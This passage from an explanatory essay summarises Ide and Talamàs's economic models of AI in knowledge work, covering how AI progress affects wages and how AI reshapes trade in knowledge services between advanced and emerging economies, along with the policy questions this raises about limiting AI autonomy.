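With the numbers in the paper's appendix, either the doctor or the AI can solve 10% of cases alone. Only the AI can solve another 30%, where the diagnosis is hard but the patient is easy. Only the doctor can solve another 20%, where the diagnosis is easy but the patient is hard. Neither can solve the remaining 40%.

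AI tries every case first and hands the ones it can't solve to humans. Nobody can sort the cases in advance, because the knowledge involved is tacit. With five machines and three doctors, for example, the machines solve two of their five cases on an average day and hand the other three to the doctors. Each doctor gets one, since a case that AI has failed to solve takes her as long as a new one would. Together, the doctors solve one of the three.

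The team has now solved three cases. The machines could have solved two of those without any doctors, and compute is abundant, so the firm has to pay two in rent. That leaves one for three doctors, or a wage of 1/3 each. In general,

wage = (share only the human can solve) / (share AI fails to solve) = the chance that the human succeeds, given that AI has failed.

Here that is 20% divided by 60%, or one third. It is also the marginal product of labor, because one more doctor would add a third of a solved case a day.

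A doctor working alone would earn only 0.30, the share of all cases she can solve. She earns more in the team, although she works no faster and knows nothing new, because AI removes cases that would have wasted her time. These are 30% of all cases, which more than makes up for the 10% it removes that she could have solved. Ide and Talamàs call this gain the *screening value* of a hierarchy. It can't arise in their earlier model, where a solver knows everything her AI workers know. Those workers take only problems she could have solved, so the team is worth forming only because answering a question takes less time than doing a whole project.

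### When better AI raises pay and when it lowers it

If AI gets even better at diagnosis, the doctor gains. Suppose it learns to solve a quarter of the cases that neither of them could solve before, which is 10% of all cases. She still solves the same 20%, but AI now fails on only 50%, so her wage rises from 0.33 to 0.40.

The effects of progress where AI is weak are harder to predict. An AI that gets better with patients takes over some cases that the doctor used to solve. It also takes over some cases with a hard diagnosis and a moderately difficult patient, which the doctor used to receive but couldn't solve. Losing the first kind lowers the share of her remaining cases that she can solve, while losing the second kind raises it.

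In a version of the appendix example, AI learns 9.6 percentage points of the cases only the doctor could solve and 20.8 points of those neither could.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves alone | 40% | 70.4% |
| Only the doctor solves | 20% | 10.4% |
| Neither solves | 40% | 19.2% |
| Machines per doctor | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Doctor's wage | 0.333 | 0.351 |

The doctor's wage has risen even though the share of cases that need a doctor has almost halved. This happens whenever AI learns a larger fraction of the cases that neither person could solve than of the cases that only the doctor could. In the table, those fractions are 52% and 48%. If they are swapped, the wage falls to 0.316. Both wage changes are small because the two fractions are nearly equal. The example shows that pay can move in either direction, but not which direction is more likely in any real occupation.

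Economists usually sort AI progress into automation, where AI takes over something people did successfully, and augmentation, where people and AI can solve new problems together. Ide and Talamàs argue that the raise in the table comes from a third source: AI has learned to solve, by itself, cases on which the doctor's effort was always wasted. They show that the same effect can occur if people go first and AI gets the cases they fail to solve, although the condition for a raise is different. With the numbers in the table, the wage of a doctor who went first would fall from 0.320 to 0.315.

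### Combining what people and AI know

So far, the doctor has not used AI's diagnosis when a case reaches her. If she can use it and deal with the patient herself, the team can solve cases that neither could solve alone. The paper calls this *knowledge integration*.

Suppose that 25 of the 40 points that neither could solve are cases of this kind. With perfect integration, the doctor succeeds on 45 of the 60 points that reach her, and her wage is 0.75. If AI then improves with patients as in the table, it takes over 30.4 points of cases, all of which the doctor was already solving, some by herself and some with AI's diagnosis. She is left with 14.6 successes out of 29.6 points, and her wage drops to 0.49.

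With perfect integration, progress in AI's weak dimension always lowers the doctor's pay, again because it removes only successes from her caseload. Progress in AI's strong dimension still raises her pay, partly because it gives her better diagnoses to work with.

A little integration may be enough to turn a raise into a pay cut. In this example, the raise disappears if the doctor can use AI's diagnosis in about 7% of the cases where it would help. Doctors who can combine their knowledge with AI's have more to lose from its progress, but they start from much higher pay. Even after the fall, they earn 0.49, well above the 0.35 a doctor earns when she can't use AI's diagnosis at all.

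Integration also affects what is worth learning. If the doctor can always rely on AI's diagnosis, she has no reason to study diagnosis unless she can become better at it than AI. If she can't always rely on AI, she needs diagnostic skill for the cases that reach her, so studying it may be worthwhile even though AI is better. Ide and Talamàs also argue that progress in AI's weak dimension can lower a person's current wage while raising the return to further training, because more of the problems AI leaves over are ones the person could solve with extra knowledge.

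### Measuring what people add

Many studies compare the performance of people using AI with that of AI alone. In the table, doctors with AI solve 60% of cases before the improvement and 80.8% afterward, while AI alone solves 40% and then 70.4%. The gap falls from 20 points to 10.4 even though doctors' marginal product rises, so a researcher who looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that doctors had become about half as valuable. She would have to divide the gap by AI's failure rate to get the right answer.

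Looking only at the gap would be correct if a doctor and AI had to work together on every case from the start. Firms in the model never choose that arrangement because doctors would spend time on cases AI can solve without them. With the original numbers and no integration, a doctor would earn 0.20 under it, less than she could earn alone.

One of the studies Ide and Talamàs have in mind is Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. On analysis and writing tasks, people averaged 3.52 alone and 4.34 with AI.

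Merali also had the models do these tasks by themselves. The models' grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best models averaged more than 6. But the grades of people working with AI stayed near 4.35 whichever model they had, with people improving the weakest models' drafts and worsening those of the best.

Measured by the gap, people's contribution is negative when they work with the best models, and dividing by AI's failure rate leaves it negative. The difficulty is that the experiment and the model describe different ways of working. In the model, a person sees only the problems AI has failed to solve, so she can't worsen the work it did well. Merali's participants worked on every task, including those the AI would have done well without them.

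A closer test would set a pass mark, give people only the work that fell below it, and measure how much of that work they raised to the mark. It would also have to measure the time they took, because people's time is the scarce resource in the model and a comparison of grades ignores it. Merali found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed by about 8%.

The experiment also points to a weakness in the model. In *The Turing Valley*, AI passes on exactly the problems it has failed to solve, which requires somebody to know when it has failed. If the people in the experiment couldn't tell a draft worth 6 from one worth 4, firms may struggle to send only the failures to their staff, and would then lose much of the benefit of using AI to screen problems.

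### What changed since the 2024 draft

The August 2024 draft had a simpler message. It assumed perfect integration throughout, so progress in AI lowered total labor income wherever AI was behind humans and raised it wherever AI was ahead. An AI that started behind in both dimensions and improved gradually would first lower pay and only later raise it. On a graph, pay forms a valley that is lowest where AI knows about as much as people do. The paper's name refers to this valley and to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human.

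In the 2026 version, the result about weak dimensions still holds under perfect integration but can fail otherwise. This substantially weakens the original claim and makes the theory harder to use for prediction, because whether progress will hurt a group of workers now depends on how well they can use AI's partial answers as well as on what AI is good at.

The draft also went further into policy. Because pay might fall for some time before recovering, Ide and Talamàs suggested temporary income support, or a rule that developers reach set thresholds of improvement before they deploy new models. They also expected workers and the owners of machines to disagree over which AI to build. Owners would prefer one that is good at everything. But unless people are weak in both dimensions, labor income is highest when AI is as bad as possible at what people do well and as good as possible at the rest.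 Such an AI can do little alone, so it is cheap to rent.

The draft also warned about the supply of compute. As AI improves, each person can support more machines, and in the table above the number doubles. If there are then too few machines, their owners can demand a share of what the team gains, and pay drops suddenly. The draft therefore suggested that governments worried about labor income keep compute plentiful. The 2026 version assumes that compute stays plentiful.

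### Knowledge work across borders

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs pointed out that the same AI could count as basic in a rich country and advanced in a developing one, because people in the rich country may know more on average. The AI would then move people into problem-solving in the rich country and into routine work in the developing one.

*The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025), which the *Journal of Monetary Economics* published in 2026, models trade between an advanced economy and an emerging one, where firms can build a knowledge hierarchy across the border. Before AI, the advanced economy specializes in solving hard problems and sells that service abroad, while the emerging economy does routine knowledge work. IESE's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026), an article for managers, gives the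 classic example of call centers in India and the Philippines whose parent companies keep their research labs in the United States.

All compute in the model is in the advanced economy. If AI is basic, it adds to the world's supply of routine workers, and firms have less reason to look for them abroad. The most knowledgeable people in the emerging economy move into problem-solving, and the workers they can help include AI agents. The advanced economy's net exports of problem-solving fall, and the emerging economy may even become the net exporter.

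Advanced AI has the opposite effect. It adds problem solvers where the compute is located, which increases demand for routine work. The advanced economy then exports more problem-solving, and the emerging economy specializes further in routine tasks. An AI that matches the staff of a call center in Manila is therefore a greater threat to the amount of work there than one that matches the specialists in head office.

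The most knowledgeable people benefit most from autonomous AI, as they do within a single country. The least knowledgeable may lose their work or, IESE warns, be left with the least successful managers.

A worldwide limit on AI autonomy involves the same trade-off between output and inequality as in a single country. But Ide and Talamàs find that if only the emerging economy bans autonomous AI, its less skilled workers gain little and its most knowledgeable people lose.

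The price of compute explains much of this. A worldwide ban makes AI's advice free. If the ban applies only in the emerging economy, owners of machines in the other region can still earn money by having them work alone, so they won't give the machines' advice away. With the AI from the one-country example that solves 85% of problems, the least knowledgeable person would earn about 0.43, the same as without any ban, instead of the 0.85 she would earn under a worldwide one. The best solvers in her country could no longer supervise AI agents, while their competitors abroad still could.

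These results come from a theoretical model, and no one has yet measured them in the real world. The paper's replication code (2025) produces four of its figures by simulating the model and uses no outside data. The direction of trade also depends on the assumption that one region has all the compute. That is a fair simplification while most compute is in the United States and a few other rich countries, but it would become less realistic if emerging economies built large data centers of their own.

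### What Ide and Talamàs tell managers and central bankers

IESE has published several articles that explain this research in plain terms. One of them, *How to understand AI's potential impact on knowledge jobs* (2024), gives the example of a law firm where an AI as good as an average associate lowers associates' pay and leads the best of them to become partners.

The 2024 article for managers and the *Journal of Political Economy* paper mean different things by AI that can't work alone, and they reach different conclusions about who gains more from it. In the article, people help an AI that can't finish a job, and more knowledgeable people gain more because they are better at helping it. In the published paper, AI advises people who do the job themselves, and the least knowledgeable gain most. A manager who read only the article could misjudge who benefits from an AI adviser. The 2026 article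 on offshoring is closer to the published result, since it links gains for junior staff to AI that assists them and losses to AI that acts on its own.

In IESE's *¿Está la IA transformando ya la economía?* (2026) ("Is AI already transforming the economy?"), which followed a June conference in Barcelona, Talamàs says it is too early to know how AI is affecting employment, especially for junior workers. He also notes that the cost of training and running AI is growing faster than the economic value it generates, and that this gap will have to close to justify current investment. If it doesn't close and investment slows, the abundant compute that his models assume would be less certain. His own empirical work has started to look at how far AI lets companies write down and spread what they know. He and Martin Beraja of UC Berkeley have proposed a measure of this, according to IESE's *AI's economic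 impact may lie in codifying organizational knowledge* (2026).

He ends the July interview by saying that AI offers enormous opportunities but that we have to make sure we are moving in the right direction. His remarks in these articles and in the slides for his central-bank talks are about jobs, pay, trade and regulation, not catastrophic risks from AI.

At the Vienna conference in May 2025, Ide and Talamàs presented the trade paper to central bankers as an example of their wider program. Their slides state that only countries that host the compute can meaningfully regulate autonomy. The paper concludes that governments need a coordinated global approach.

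The two statements fit together if coordination mainly means agreement among the countries with data centers. The model has only one such region, which could limit autonomy everywhere by restricting its own machines. If there were several, firms could avoid one region's limits by renting autonomous AI from another. Each region would also lose income by agreeing to a limit, since in the one-country model limiting autonomy reduces the rent on compute to zero. Less skilled workers in emerging economies would be among the main beneficiaries of a limit, but their governments have no machines to restrict and would have to persuade the governments that do.
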